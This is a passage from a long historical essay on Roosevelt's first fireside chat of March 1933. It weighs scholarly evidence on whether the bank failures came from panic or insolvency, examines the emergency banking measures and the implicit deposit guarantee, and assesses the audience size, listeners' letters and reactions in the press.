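The phrase "real value" is the hardest part of Roosevelt's explanation to judge. His account is right if assets were cheap in February 1933 only because every bank was selling. But if they were cheap because borrowers could not repay, many banks were insolvent, and the depositors who withdrew their money had good reason to.

In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz made the classic case that illiquidity caused many of the bank failures. As Calomiris and Mason summarise it, they identified four banking crises between late 1930 and March 1933 and argued that many of the banks that failed were solvent. They thought a "contagion of fear" followed the failure of the Bank of United States, a large New York bank, in December 1930, and they blamed the Federal Reserve for not supplying banks with the cash they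 needed. Other scholars have since found that the Bank of United States was insolvent.

Wicker accepted that panics mattered but thought the early ones were regional. He estimated that only 38 percent of the more than 5,000 banks that closed from 1930 to 1932 did so during the first three crises. He agreed with Friedman and Schwartz that the crisis of early 1933 was national.

Calomiris and Mason argue that insolvency caused most of the failures. They combined the balance sheets of nearly all Federal Reserve member banks with data on local unemployment, farming and building to estimate how likely each bank was to fail at a given time. They then checked whether more banks failed during the crises than their model predicted. They found no excess failures in late 1930 or mid-1931, and only a small excess in late 1931. They conclude that most banks that failed from 1930 to 1932 did so because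 they or their local economies were weak.

In January and February 1933, however, bank failures rose sharply in a way that the banks' condition did not explain. Calomiris and Mason suggest that there may have been a real panic, or that their model may have left out something important, such as the expectation that Roosevelt would take the dollar off gold. The second possibility is awkward for Roosevelt's account, because he spoke of "undermined confidence" without saying who had undermined it, and he had refused to make the pledge on the dollar that Hoover wanted.

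Their sample also leaves out banks that didn't belong to the Federal Reserve System. Those banks held 27 percent of deposits in 1929 and failed more often than member banks. Richardson covers all banks, using Federal Reserve records in which officials noted the causes of each suspension of business. They listed heavy withdrawals as a primary cause of nearly half the suspensions, and bad or frozen assets as a primary cause of about half. Nearly three-quarters of the banks that closed because of financial difficulties were insolvent.

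In the autumn of 1930, more than 40 percent of the banks that closed soon reopened, but in the winter of 1933, receivers liquidated almost all of the failed banks at a loss. The 1933 finding excludes banks that were shut only because of official holidays, so it does not measure how many of those were sound.

In *The Lessons from the Banking Panics in the United States*, Bordo and Landon-Lane (2010) used Richardson's data in a statistical model of how shocks spread through the economy. They found that illiquidity played a key role in bank failures during the crises that Friedman and Schwartz identified. Their disagreement with Calomiris and Mason is partly about timing, since illiquidity could matter a great deal during the panics even if most failures over the whole period had other causes.

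Recent work on a longer period favours insolvency as the explanation for bank failures. Correia and colleagues report in their review that the assets of national banks that failed between 1865 and 1934 yielded on average only 75 percent of what the banks owed. The figure was slightly lower, at 72 percent, for banks that had suffered large withdrawals before failing. Only 8 percent of failures involved a run on a solvent bank if failure itself destroyed none of a bank's value, or 22 percent if it destroyed a fifth. Correia and colleagues treat the Depression as a partial exception, because more banks failed at its height than their earlier condition would predict.

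Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) also studied runs that banks survived. For *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, they used language models to find 3,984 runs in newspapers from 1863 to 1934. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59 percent of those that suffered a run failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed after one. The economists also identified 53 runs on national banks that newspapers attributed to misinformation or confusion, the closest match in the records to a Diamond and Dybvig run. Only 11 percent of these ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent.

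This suggests that false rumours alone seldom destroyed sound banks, but sound banks were not necessarily safe in March 1933. In the newspaper reports, strong banks survived by paying out cash conspicuously, borrowing from other banks, finding new capital or suspending payments. *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) adds that some required 30 or 60 days' notice for withdrawals from savings accounts. By early March, borrowing from other banks was much harder because they were losing cash too. Suspension was still possible, and was often combined with an inspection to establish whether a bank was solvent. Roosevelt imposed both on the whole country.

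Roosevelt told the public essentially the truth if Friedman and Schwartz are right. If Calomiris and Mason are right, his explanation still holds for the few weeks he was describing, since even they find failures in early 1933 that the banks' condition does not explain. But their account would mean that he misled listeners about how the banks had become so vulnerable. Silber notes that even Friedman and Schwartz thought banks had less capital than their books showed, because the banks valued assets at more than the market would pay.

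The evidence fits a combination of bank losses and panic better than either alone. Three years of losses had left many banks weak or insolvent, and then a general rush for cash overwhelmed the sound ones too. Roosevelt described the rush accurately. He was less candid about the losses, which he blamed on a minority of bankers.

Roosevelt was probably right that most bankers were neither crooks nor speculators, but he left the Depression out of his explanation. Even an honest banker's loans could become worthless. Calomiris and Mason note that American law prevented banks from branching across state lines, and often within a state, so a slump in local farming could ruin a carefully run bank. Nearly 15,000 banks disappeared between 1920 and 1933, about half of them before 1930.

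### Does explaining banking calm depositors?

Roosevelt expected people who understood banking to cooperate, but understanding it does not necessarily make them calmer. A depositor who learns that her bank holds 10 cents in cash for each dollar it owes has a new reason to withdraw her money before others do. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, depositors understand banking perfectly and still run if they expect others to.

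Several studies in Correia and colleagues' review compare how informed and uninformed depositors behaved in real runs. Rajkamal Iyer, Manju Puri and Nicholas Ryan found that informed depositors in India stayed when a rumour caused uninformed ones to withdraw, but ran when there was a serious risk that the bank was insolvent. Cormac Ó Gráda and Eugene White found something similar at a New York savings bank. It withstood a run by uninformed depositors in 1854 but had to suspend payments in 1857, when better-informed depositors started the run.

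Better-informed depositors may also differ from others in wealth or connections. These researchers observed runs but did not test whether explaining banking to depositors changed their behavior, so their results are only indirect evidence about a speech like Roosevelt's. Still, they suggest that information about a particular bank can stop an unjustified run or start a justified one. In Greece, after the debt crisis of 2014–15, Nikolaos Artavanis and colleagues attributed two-thirds of withdrawals to worsening conditions and the rest to depositors' concern about what others would do. An explanation of banking might prevent some of that last third, but people with money in a weak bank would still have good reason to withdraw it.

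To judge whether their own bank was sound, listeners had to rely on the government's decision about which banks could reopen, not on Roosevelt's explanation of banking.

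## What did he promise about the reopened banks, and what stood behind the promise?

Roosevelt gave listeners five assurances about the banks and put a limit on each. The table quotes the recording. Two of the quoted phrases, the dismissal of worry about state banks and the exception for hoarders, are missing from the printed text in the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Documents and Statements Pertaining to the Banking Emergency* (1933).

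| Subject | What he assured people | How he limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks would open | Those that the Treasury had "already found to be sound" | "I do not promise you that every bank will be reopened" |
| Cash | "the banks that reopen will be able to meet every legitimate call" | "except, of course, the hysterical demands of hoarders" |
| Banks opening later | "in exactly the same status as the bank that opens tomorrow" | "subject, of course, to the Government's physical ability to complete its survey" |
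| State banks outside the Federal Reserve | "There is no occasion for that worry" | State officials would license them, and he was "confident" they would be careful |
| Safety | Money was "safer" in a reopened bank than "under the mattress" | He did not promise "that individual losses will not be suffered" |

Roosevelt never used the word "guarantee" or said that the government would repay anyone. He also did not say which depositors might lose money. He had already told listeners that reopened banks were safe, so most of them probably assumed that any losses would fall on people whose banks stayed shut.

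Roosevelt was making a strong claim when he said money was safer in a reopened bank than under a mattress, because banks had been failing by the thousand for three years. Cash kept at home could burn or be stolen, but it was not exposed to a bank failure. He was in effect saying that a licensed bank was less likely to fail its depositors than a house was to catch fire or be burgled.

The word "legitimate" mattered too. On 9 March Woodin had said that reopened banks would be able to "meet all demands". By Sunday the promise was narrower, and a Treasury regulation issued that day gave the difference legal force by barring banks from allowing any withdrawal they believed in good faith was for hoarding. Before paying out a large or unusual sum, a bank could demand a sworn statement of what the money was for. A depositor who wanted her cash because she distrusted the bank was officially a hoarder,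 so the promise excluded the withdrawals that make up a run. Diamond and Dybvig's model shows why a government might want such a rule, since the rule lets people who need cash withdraw it and stops everyone else. But Silber thinks the rule was more likely to frighten people than to assure them that the banks were sound.

### The three-day timetable

Roosevelt had announced the schedule in a press statement on Saturday 11 March. Banks in the twelve cities with a Federal Reserve Bank would open on Monday 13 March. Banks in about 250 other cities with a recognised clearing house (an association through which local banks settle cheques with each other) would follow on Tuesday. Banks everywhere else would begin to open on Wednesday. Roosevelt said this schedule gave the Reserve Banks time to ship new currency to smaller places.

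Ordering the banks by location also hid how officials had ranked them. Ogden Mills's plan of 4 March had sorted banks into three classes. Class A banks could pay everyone at once, Class B banks needed help, and Class C banks could open only after reorganisation, if at all. Mills wanted the Class A banks to open first, so that the public could watch them pay before the weaker ones opened. If the government had announced a timetable by class, every depositor whose bank was due to open on Wednesday would have known to worry. Dighe reports that officials kept the classifications secret for fear of stigma. The Treasury also declined, at least for the time being, to publish a list of licensed banks, saying that one would take too long to compile, so people would have to find out from their own bank.

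A late opening was therefore no sign of weakness while the timetable was running, but by Wednesday evening a bank still closed anywhere was conspicuously late. The Treasury had not finished processing the applications. That day Woodin quoted Roosevelt's sentence about equal status and asked the public to treat banks licensed later as if they already had their licences.

Roosevelt also announced the schedule before the inspections were finished, when, Awalt recalls, officials "still did not know what banks would be opened". They knew even less about the roughly 11,000 state banks outside the Federal Reserve System. On 10 March the Treasury told state banking superintendents that neither it nor the Federal Reserve had enough information to judge these banks, and asked the states to license only sound ones. Awalt and many of his colleagues thought it was a mistake to hand the decision back to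 the states, but they did not have time to judge the banks themselves. When Roosevelt told people not to worry about state banks, he was vouching for decisions that 48 state governments would make about banks his own officials could not assess.

### Cash from the Federal Reserve

Title IV of the Emergency Banking Act let the Federal Reserve supply the cash that Roosevelt had promised. If depositors ask for $40 from the bank in the earlier example, which has $100 of deposits, $10 in cash and $100 of good loans, the bank needs another $30. If it has run out of assets that its regional Reserve Bank normally accepts, it can give the Reserve Bank a promissory note for $30 and pledge its other loans as security. It pays a penalty rate at least one percentage point above the Reserve Bank's highest ordinary rate.

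The Reserve Bank can then deposit that promissory note with the Treasury and receive new currency worth up to 90 percent of the note's estimated value, or $27. It has to provide the other $3 from its existing supply. If it deposited government bonds instead, it could receive new currency equal to their full face value. The new currency, called Federal Reserve Bank notes, needed no gold behind it, so the gold requirement that had constrained the New York bank in early March no longer limited how much cash the system could produce.

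Roosevelt told listeners that the new notes were "not fiat currency" because the Reserve Banks would issue them only on adequate security. Bank assets or government bonds did back the notes, but his order of 10 March stopped banks from paying out gold without Treasury permission.

The scheme had a precedent. When war broke out in Europe in 1914, the Treasury used the Aldrich-Vreeland Act to issue about $386 million of emergency currency, and the panic passed. Silber argues that this success made Title IV credible to people who remembered it. Accounts differ on who thought of the 1933 scheme. Woodin told Moley that he thought of it while playing his guitar. Awalt says that it came from Mills's circle, where Emanuel Goldenweiser of the Federal Reserve's staff had suggested using the existing system instead of printing scrip, a temporary substitute for money.

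Roosevelt's assurance about state banks had a gap, because only members of the Federal Reserve System could borrow against their ordinary loans under Title IV. He said that state banks "can and will" receive help from member banks and the RFC. On Monday Woodin was already answering questions about how this would work. A state bank outside the System could borrow directly from a Reserve Bank for up to 90 days if it had government bonds to pledge. Otherwise it had to go through a member bank, which could take over some of its loans and borrow against them. Congress did not let state banks outside the System borrow directly on other security until 24 March.

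### Capital from the government

The insolvent bank in the earlier example, with $95 of assets against $100 of deposits, needs capital rather than another loan. Title III allowed the Treasury Secretary, with the President's approval, to ask the RFC to buy preferred shares in such a bank. These shares paid a dividend of up to 6 percent and ranked ahead of ordinary shares but behind depositors. If the RFC bought $15 of them, the bank would have $110 of assets against $100 of deposits, and the RFC's money would absorb further losses before depositors did.

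Private investors had been reluctant to buy new ordinary shares in banks because shareholders could be made to pay in more money if the bank failed. Preferred shares carried no such liability. Awalt credits the idea to Franklin Fort, a New Jersey banker and former Republican congressman who took it to Hoover in March 1932. The Comptroller of the Currency at the time objected that another law to help banks might alarm the public. When Fort raised the idea again in January 1933, Awalt suggested bringing in the RFC as a buyer, and he had the draft in his safe when the crisis came.

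Title III provided little money for the first reopenings. Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*, notes that the RFC had authorised only $15 million of Title III capital by the end of March, and that the big New York banks strongly resisted using it. Awalt says that officials licensed some banks that needed capital, expecting to provide it later. For depositors in those banks, Roosevelt's assurance on 12 March depended partly on money the government had not yet provided.

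### The telegram of 11 March

Title IV did not require a Reserve Bank to lend. It provided that a Reserve Bank "may" lend on security that satisfied it, so a cautious one could refuse poor security. Each of the twelve Reserve Banks had its own management, and its shareholders were the commercial banks in its district. If one of them turned down a reopened bank during a run, that bank would close again, breaking Roosevelt's promise within days.

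Awalt and Woodin tried to prevent this by making each Reserve Bank approve every licence in its district. They reasoned that a Reserve Bank that had approved a bank would have to back it "to the hilt". Eugene Meyer of the Federal Reserve Board objected that licensing was the Treasury's responsibility. The argument became so bitter that Woodin refused to go back to the Board's offices, where Meyer's staff had a stenographer take down everything he said. The Treasury eventually got its way.

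In a minutes entry that Silber dates to 10 March, the directors of the New York Reserve Bank recorded that the Reserve Banks had become "in effect guarantors of the deposits of the reopened banks". According to the entry, the Reserve Banks had no legal duty to pay but did have "a large moral responsibility". The New York bank asked the government to cover its losses.

On 11 March Woodin quoted Roosevelt's answer in a telegram to George Harrison, the bank's head. Roosevelt accepted that the Reserve Banks would inevitably lose money on some of their emergency loans, and said there was "definitely an obligation on the federal government" to reimburse them. He wrote, "I shall ask the Congress to indemnify" them, and was confident that Congress would agree.

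This was a promise to ask Congress for the money, since only Congress could commit it. The New York directors noticed this, and the next day they resolved that no bank should open without their approval until the government legally took over the responsibility, because they would carry most of the burden of supporting any bank that opened.

Still, the telegram filled an important gap in the law. Title IV allowed loans against sound assets, and an insolvent bank runs out of sound assets before it has paid all its depositors. A Reserve Bank that kept lending past that point might not be repaid. Roosevelt told the Reserve Banks in it that the government would bear such losses. That commitment turned Title IV from a generous lending scheme into something much closer to deposit insurance.

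The decision whether to reopen the Bank of America in California tested the arrangement. The bank had 410 branches and more than $600 million in deposits, and in July 1932 an examiner had warned that it would be in jeopardy if conditions did not improve. A later report did not show it to be insolvent. Awalt wanted it open because he thought that if it stayed shut, large banks as far away as Chicago should not open either. But John Calkins, head of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, refused to recommend reopening it.

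Awalt recalls that they argued with Calkins by telephone from about six in the evening until two in the morning, Washington time, when he finally agreed. In Dighe's shorter version, drawn from a history of the bank, Woodin asked Calkins whether he would take responsibility for keeping it closed. Calkins said no, and Woodin replied, "Well, then, the bank will open." In Awalt's account Calkins took on a duty to support the bank, but in Dighe's he only declined to keep it closed.

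### Silber's case for an implicit guarantee

Silber argues that all this amounted to full deposit insurance for the reopened banks, with no upper limit, although no law established it. The formal federal insurance that began in January 1934 initially covered only $2,500 per depositor, which left people with large balances a reason to run. He also thinks something other than the inspections must have persuaded financially sophisticated depositors, since they would have seen that a week was too short to inspect so many banks.

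In Silber's reading, Roosevelt addressed two audiences, whom he identified in his first sentence as the few who understood banking and the majority who did not. While most listeners heard a calm voice and the line about the mattress, financiers heard that the Reserve Banks could now issue currency against ordinary bank assets, from which they could work out that reopened banks would not run out of cash. Moley offers some support for this in his 1939 memoir, where he wrote that the planners had aimed to win over conservative business and banking leaders first and, through them, the general public.

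Silber's best evidence comes from newspapers. On 10 March the *Wall Street Journal* explained that reopened banks could get the cash they needed from the Reserve Banks under Title IV. The next day a *New York Times* headline read "Deposit Guarantee Seen in Bank Law", and the story attributed this view to government officials. On 13 March the *Times* reported that some bankers thought the government "practically guarantees, not officially but morally," the deposits in banks it allowed to reopen. They reasoned that the government was calling these banks 100 percent sound and assuring them of enough currency. The *Times* added that the RFC's power to buy bank shares fitted this theory.

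The wording is close to that of the New York Reserve Bank's minutes. Silber notes that Woodin, a director there until 3 March, could easily have arranged a discreet disclosure, but says there is no evidence of a deliberate leak.

These reports are good evidence that some bankers and officials saw a guarantee in the Emergency Banking Act, but weaker evidence that Roosevelt signalled one in his speech. The 11 March headline appeared the day before he spoke. The bankers in the Monday paper were apparently talking on Sunday, probably before he went on air at ten that night, and their argument was about the Act. His address may have confirmed what they already thought.

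Silber concedes that most Americans did not read the *Times*, and that the public knew nothing of the Reserve Banks' reluctance or the promise to cover their losses. A secret telegram could help a bank pay its depositors on Monday but could not persuade them on Sunday night that the bank would pay. For Silber's explanation to hold for ordinary depositors, confidence must have spread to them from bankers and editors. That is plausible, and Moley expected it, but Silber shows only that depositors came back, not that this was the reason.

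### Roosevelt's objection to guaranteeing deposits

Roosevelt was firmly against deposit insurance. On 8 March he described to reporters a town with three banks (Roosevelt 1933, *Press Conference* transcript). The first could eventually repay its depositors in full, the second could repay half of what it owed, and the third only a tenth. If the government guaranteed every deposit in full, he said, it would lose 50 percent at the second bank and 90 percent at the third, and the guarantee would encourage unsound banking in future. He thought it better for depositors in bad banks to take the loss than for the government to go further into debt.

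In a longer excerpt of the exchange, quoted in a Cato Institute essay, a reporter suggested that the new system would need a guarantee, and Roosevelt replied, "The government isn't going to guarantee any banks." He had called deposit insurance dangerous in a private letter in October 1932, and in June 1933 he threatened to veto the banking bill that created it. The essay accepts Silber's argument and concludes that Roosevelt was "not being entirely candid" with the reporters.

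That may be too harsh. On 8 March Congress had not received the Emergency Banking Act, and the telegram came three days later. He was also using his example to object to guaranteeing bad banks along with good ones. If the government allowed only the first of his three banks to open, it could guarantee every open bank in town and lose nothing. So he could consistently reject general insurance and support an unspoken guarantee for licensed banks, provided the inspectors could tell the three banks apart.

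Roosevelt's remarks complicate Silber's press evidence. He first gave his argument against a guarantee off the record, but when a reporter asked to use it as background, he agreed, as long as the stories did not make average depositors doubt their own banks. Washington correspondents therefore knew that Roosevelt opposed a guarantee when their newspapers began reporting that the new law contained one.

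### Could anyone trust the inspections?

The Treasury told the states that it would license a member bank only if satisfied that it was "a sound going institution", but did not say how it would decide. Officials had a few days to judge about 7,000 member banks, mostly from examination reports that could be months old.

Wigmore argues that such a review could not have created much confidence, because "there were no standards for judging which banks should reopen". Officers of the New York Reserve Bank complained at the time that the task was impossible. They said it was "not humanly possible" to accurately value one group of banks, which held about $1 billion in deposits, and that those banks' future depended almost entirely on the future of business.

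Dighe gives more examples of how rough the work was. George Norris, head of the Philadelphia Reserve Bank, had 800 examination reports to get through in a weekend. Instead, he and the president of a large local bank listed the banks they both thought were sound. In 1944 Walter Wyatt, the Federal Reserve Board's lawyer, asked Ballantine in a letter what would have happened to public confidence "if we had published the formula finally adopted". Wigmore may therefore be wrong that there were no standards, but Wyatt evidently did not think the ones they used would have reassured anybody.

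Awalt's estimates give some idea of what officials meant by "sound". He told a Senate committee on 9 March that about 2,600 of the 5,938 national banks could open without the new law, and about 5,300 with it. The law let officials license not only banks that could pay everyone at once but also, in general, those that were not insolvent and had assets to borrow against. It did not make any borrower more likely to repay a loan. About half the banks Awalt expected to open would do so only because the government was now willing to support them.

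Dighe nevertheless thinks that the review did much to restore confidence. Depositors feared that their banks were insolvent as well as short of cash, and new banknotes would not relieve the fear of insolvency. They had little way of knowing how hurried the inspections were, and even the *Wall Street Journal* and *Business Week* did not question them. Frederick Lewis Allen, a popular historian of the period, similarly thought in 1939 that the panic might have returned if people had realised that nobody could separate sound banks from unsound ones in a few days.

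Dighe's evidence from the press is mostly an absence of criticism, which would fit Silber's theory equally well. An editor who believed that the government would cover any losses had little reason to ask how carefully it had examined the banks. But under Dighe's explanation, ordinary depositors would have had to infer much less. Roosevelt told them directly that officials were checking the banks, whereas they would have had to work out the guarantee from a law they had probably not read.

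Wigmore gives most of the credit to a third factor, the controls on gold and foreign exchange. They stopped large and foreign depositors from moving their money whether or not they trusted Roosevelt, and many did not. This explains well why the drain of gold stopped, but not as well why people brought back ordinary banknotes, which they were free to keep at home.

Silber and Dighe may each be right about different people. Bankers had good reason to doubt the inspections and could see the support behind the licences, while most other depositors had heard about the inspections but knew little about the support. That support mattered most to depositors at unsound banks that might get a licence by mistake, the banks Awalt had tried to warn Roosevelt about on Saturday night. Roosevelt had just given those depositors a reason to think they did not need a guarantee.

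## How did listeners, newspapers and bankers receive the address?

Popular accounts usually put Roosevelt's audience that Sunday night at 60 million people, and Time states the figure as fact. The encyclopedia entry *Fireside Chats* more cautiously describes around 150 stations carrying the address into an estimated 20 million homes, "reaching perhaps sixty million Americans". That is exactly three people per home, so the audience figure probably comes from multiplying the number of homes by three.

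But fewer than 20 million American homes had a radio at the time. *CBS Radio Count Totals 17,313,000* (1931), in the trade magazine Broadcasting, reported that the 1930 census had found 12,078,345, which was about 40 percent of households. The Heinl Report (1933), a radio industry newsletter, printed a count of 16,809,562 for January 1933, or 56.2 percent. A table in Radio Today (1939) appears to list the same number for 1932 and 20,402,369 for 1933. If so, about 20 million homes had a radio around the end of 1933, and someone may later have mistaken that figure for the number that tuned in that March.

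The country had about 30 million homes and 125 million people, so roughly 70 million people lived in homes with a radio. For 60 million to have heard Roosevelt, six out of seven people in those homes would have had to listen, leaving aside visitors from homes without one. *Feeling Political Through the Radio* (Amico, 2022) cites an audience of 79 percent of all Americans for his talk two days after Pearl Harbor, when about 90 percent of homes had a radio. APM Reports gives a lower peak for his chats, 70 percent of listeners, which in 1933 would have meant about 49 million people. An audience of 60 million is therefore possible, but only if people with radios at home listened to a talk about banking at nearly the same rate as they did after Pearl Harbor.

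Many listeners were at home with little else to do. According to the Heinl Report, cinemas were reportedly losing $1 million a day during the bank holiday, and people who normally paid to go bowling or to nightclubs were sitting by their radios instead. Broadcasting (1950) described the audience on 12 March as probably the largest in radio history up to then.

The address aired at seven in the evening on the Pacific coast. Virginia Miller of Sierra Madre, California, wrote to Roosevelt the next day that many of her acquaintances had missed it because they were coming home from Sunday outings or leaving for church or entertainment. She suggested that he speak for one to five minutes at the start of popular weekday programmes, when most people had already tuned in.

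Radio ownership was also very uneven. According to 1930 census figures given by Museum.tv, half of urban families owned a radio but only 21 percent of farm families did, and the share of homes with one ranged from 63 percent in New Jersey to 5 percent in Mississippi. This probably mattered less for bank runs than it might seem, because the average radio cost $48 in 1932 and most people who could not afford one would not have had much in the bank either. Farmers with savings but no electricity were an exception.

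### How much mail did he get?

The usual figures for Roosevelt's mail are not specific to this speech or to March 1933. Smith (2014), in *Letters to Franklin Delano Roosevelt*, writes that a fireside chat could bring in some 450,000 letters, cards and telegrams, and that Roosevelt received more than 8,000 a day on average, ten times as many as Hoover. *Fireside Chats* describes 40,000 letters after a broadcast as "not unusual". The 450,000 figure is presumably a peak, and 40,000 more typical.

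Even the daily average looks high. Lawrence and Cornelia Levine edited the only published collection of listeners' responses to the chats. Amico quotes their estimate that Roosevelt received 15 to 30 million letters in all, or roughly 3,400 to 6,800 a day over his presidency. Harris writes only that mail and telegrams "poured into the White House" after the first address, and it would be hard to be more precise.

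### What listeners wrote

One of the five letters in History Matters' *You have a marvelous radio voice, distinct and clear* is from Frank Cregg, a justice of the New York Supreme Court. He had Republican and Democratic neighbours at his home in Syracuse when the radio announced that Roosevelt would speak at ten. They disagreed about whether Roosevelt would succeed, and some were "frantic" and hoped he would let them withdraw their life savings. Nobody spoke during the address, and when it ended, Cregg wrote, they said in unison, "We are saved." Those who had been frantic said they would leave their money in the banks.

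Cregg admired Roosevelt, and he reported what his neighbours said in company, not what they did when their banks opened. Still, his letter describes almost exactly what must happen to stop a run in Diamond and Dybvig's model. Each neighbour heard Roosevelt's assurances and then heard the others say they would not withdraw their money.

Viola Hazelberger, a high school student in Minneapolis, wrote to Roosevelt as soon as the broadcast finished. She had planned to withdraw her money when the city's banks reopened, but changed her mind when he said it would be safer there than under a mattress. Her letter is unusually good evidence because she named both her earlier plan and the sentence that changed it. She said she had regained faith in the banks "due to your earnest beliefs", and did not mention the inspections that Dighe emphasises or the implicit guarantee that Silber does.

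The History Matters collection, Powell's *Sample Letters* and *J. F. Bando Letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1933) together contain twelve letters, some abridged. Most of the writers do not discuss their plans for their money. Only Cregg and Hazelberger describe anyone changing their mind about a withdrawal. None of the twelve promises to return hoarded cash to a bank, although people queued to do so in the following days.

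Several writers were grateful that they could follow Roosevelt. Chester Bruns of Chicago asked lawyers, brokers, lift operators, doctors and janitors what they thought, and quoted an old janitor who said, "even my boy could understand". Mary Woodruff of Glenolden, Pennsylvania, whose letter Amico quotes, asked Roosevelt to keep talking "in one-syllable words". These listeners may not have understood fractional reserve banking any better after the address, but they believed they did and liked him for it.

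Others wrote about his voice. James Green of Cincinnati told him that it was "distinct and clear" and that Roosevelt had seemed to be across the room. Miller heard "human sympathy and tenderness" in it. Amico reports that Roosevelt spoke 30 percent more slowly in the chats than was usual on radio. In letters about all the chats, Amico finds that listeners most often described his tone as "sincere", followed by "honest", "earnest" and "frank". Listeners could not tell from a broadcast whether he had these qualities, and a skilled speaker can sound sincere while making a promise he cannot keep.

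Listeners seem to have been moved most by a president bothering to explain himself to them. Bando, who lived in Brooklyn and claimed to be "of little or no consequence", felt that Roosevelt had walked in, sat down and explained how he was tackling the job that Bando and other citizens had given him. F. B. Graham and his wife, in Dubuque, Iowa, who had lost what little they had, also described the address as a personal visit, and felt when it ended that their "friend" had gone home. A. W. Thomas, a doctor in Youngstown, Ohio, thanked Roosevelt for being patient with people who knew less than he did, and promised to be patient in return.

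Newton Fetter, a minister in Cambridge, Massachusetts, listened with a group of students and wrote that they now felt they were part of the government and had "some responsibility". Roosevelt had asked for something close to this when he told listeners that the problem was theirs as much as his. Hoover had made this responsibility a test of loyalty, but listeners such as Fetter and Bando seem to have taken Roosevelt's explanation as a sign of respect.

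Many letter writers responded to the speech and the week before it together. Bando praised "forceful, direct and honest action", and Woodruff told Roosevelt that he had "wrought miracles this week". Those listeners might have ignored the same words from someone who had not just acted so quickly, and their letters do not show how much of their confidence came from the address.

Jane Covant of Fair Haven, New Jersey, had been out of work for almost a year, and her savings were stuck in a closed bank. She wrote that saving even a little had meant "continual pinching, planning, scraping, and self-denial", and thanked Roosevelt for a new lease on life. Most American banks were still closed on 13 March, so hers may have been waiting to reopen. But she described losing her job and her bank some time ago, so the bank may have failed earlier. In that case, she was grateful even though Roosevelt had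 given her no firm reason to expect her money back. Warm letters like hers are good evidence that he raised people's spirits, but weaker evidence that they thought their own bank was safe.

Eugene Krell of St. Louis was the only one of the twelve to argue with Roosevelt. He accepted that the president had stabilised the banks but asked, "Then what?" Krell doubted that any careful banker would risk depositors' money on a business in 1933. He compared what Roosevelt had done so far to an ant carrying one grain out of a huge granary. Krell was right that a bank can be safe for depositors and still be of little use to merchants, and the address did not deal with that problem.

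### What the letters can show

George Gallup did not begin publishing national opinion polls until 1935, so no survey measured how Americans reacted to the address. Letters to Roosevelt are a poor substitute because people chose whether to write. A listener who still wanted her cash had little reason to tell him so, since he had just called such demands hysterical.

The writers were not all prosperous or well educated, however. The Levines cite a study of Roosevelt's mail over five days in March 1934, in which almost half the letters came from labourers, 17 percent from businessmen, 15 percent from farmers and 14 percent from clerical workers. Although these letters arrived a year after the banking address, they suggest that ordinary people wrote much of his mail. Those who wrote may still have been more enthusiastic than other labourers and farmers. Ryfe (2001), in *From media audience to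 media public*, used 380 randomly selected letters about the first ten chats. Random selection avoids the bias of an editor choosing the most touching letters, but the sample still excludes people who never wrote.

Staff may also have thrown away hostile letters, since the Levines say that an unknown number have disappeared. But Smith reproduces angry letters from later years, including one from October 1934 that called a speech "a display of mental incompetency". The White House evidently kept some such mail, so the lack of anything comparable among the letters from March 1933 probably reflects a friendlier mood.

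The letters are most useful for showing what people heard in the address and why some of them trusted it. They show that it changed some minds, including Hazelberger's, but not how many. According to History Cooperative, however, Roosevelt treated his mail as a gauge of public opinion and cited it against opponents in politics and the press.

### Newspapers, bankers and politicians

Time's *The Roosevelt Week*, published that March, described a "neighborly" talk that explained banking "in A. B. C. fashion". By May, Time was calling it "a historic success". According to the Heinl Report of 16 March, the White House felt that the immediate and favorable response confirmed Roosevelt's belief in radio as the simplest and most effective way to reach people. In his second talk, which Fountain transcribes, Roosevelt said that the first "did much to restore confidence".

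Broadcasters also praised the address, though they had an interest in doing so. Their national association's bulletin, *Beer Advertising Permitted* (NAB Reports, 1933), called it an important chapter in the history of broadcasting and reported that officials found the public's reaction "most gratifying". The association's president had spent most of the previous two weeks in Washington pledging the industry's cooperation. The bulletin's lead story was that the Senate had just rejected, by two votes, a ban on advertising beer by radio in dry states.

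The best-known comment came from Will Rogers, a humorist whose short daily column ran in newspapers nationwide. He joked that Roosevelt had taken a dry subject and made everybody understand it, even the bankers. Rogers was praising Roosevelt's clarity and mocking an unpopular profession, so the line is not evidence of what bankers thought. A year earlier, in a remark collected by Will Rogers Today, he had written that people's minds "are changed through observation and not through argument". If that was true of depositors, many would have waited to see whether the banks paid out on Monday.

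Bankers already had the Emergency Banking Act, and those who spoke to the *New York Times* that weekend were more interested in the guarantee they saw in it than in the address. After Roosevelt's later talk of 30 September 1934, C. H. Van Scoy of Seattle wrote to him that, according to the radio news, bankers were dissatisfied because he had not made the promises they had hoped for.

Republican voters seem to have liked the first address, although much of the evidence comes from Roosevelt's admirers. Bertha Lindquist of Minneapolis wrote that her mother-in-law, a "hard shelled Republican" of seventy, jumped from her chair and said, "Isn't he a fine man." Mrs. Paul Russell of Haskell, Oklahoma, reported that even "hide bound Republicans" were predicting greatness for him. Woodruff is a better witness because she was describing her own reaction. She said she was politically "on the opposite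 side of the fence", but she had written to ask her Republican senator, David Reed, to stand by Roosevelt. Carolyn Harrow of New York, who had voted for the Socialist candidate in November, thought people would come to mention Roosevelt in the same breath as Lincoln.

Critics on the left objected to what Roosevelt had done about the banks rather than to how he explained it. William Lemke, a congressman from North Dakota, complained that Roosevelt had driven the money changers out on 4 March and that they were all back by the 9th. Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico later regretted that Roosevelt had not nationalised the banks when he could have done so without protest. Roosevelt had told listeners that there was nothing radical in the process, and this was what Lemke and Cutting disliked about it.

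Critics on the right complained about Roosevelt's power. Russell mentioned "fault finders" who said that America now had a king, and replied that if so, the country must have needed one. Some listeners who had trusted Roosevelt came to share the fault finders' view. In April 1935 Raymond Click of Prospect, Ohio, called the latest chat "glorified propaganda" in a letter to Roosevelt and said he was ashamed of once having had some faith in him.

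## Did the speech bring the money back?

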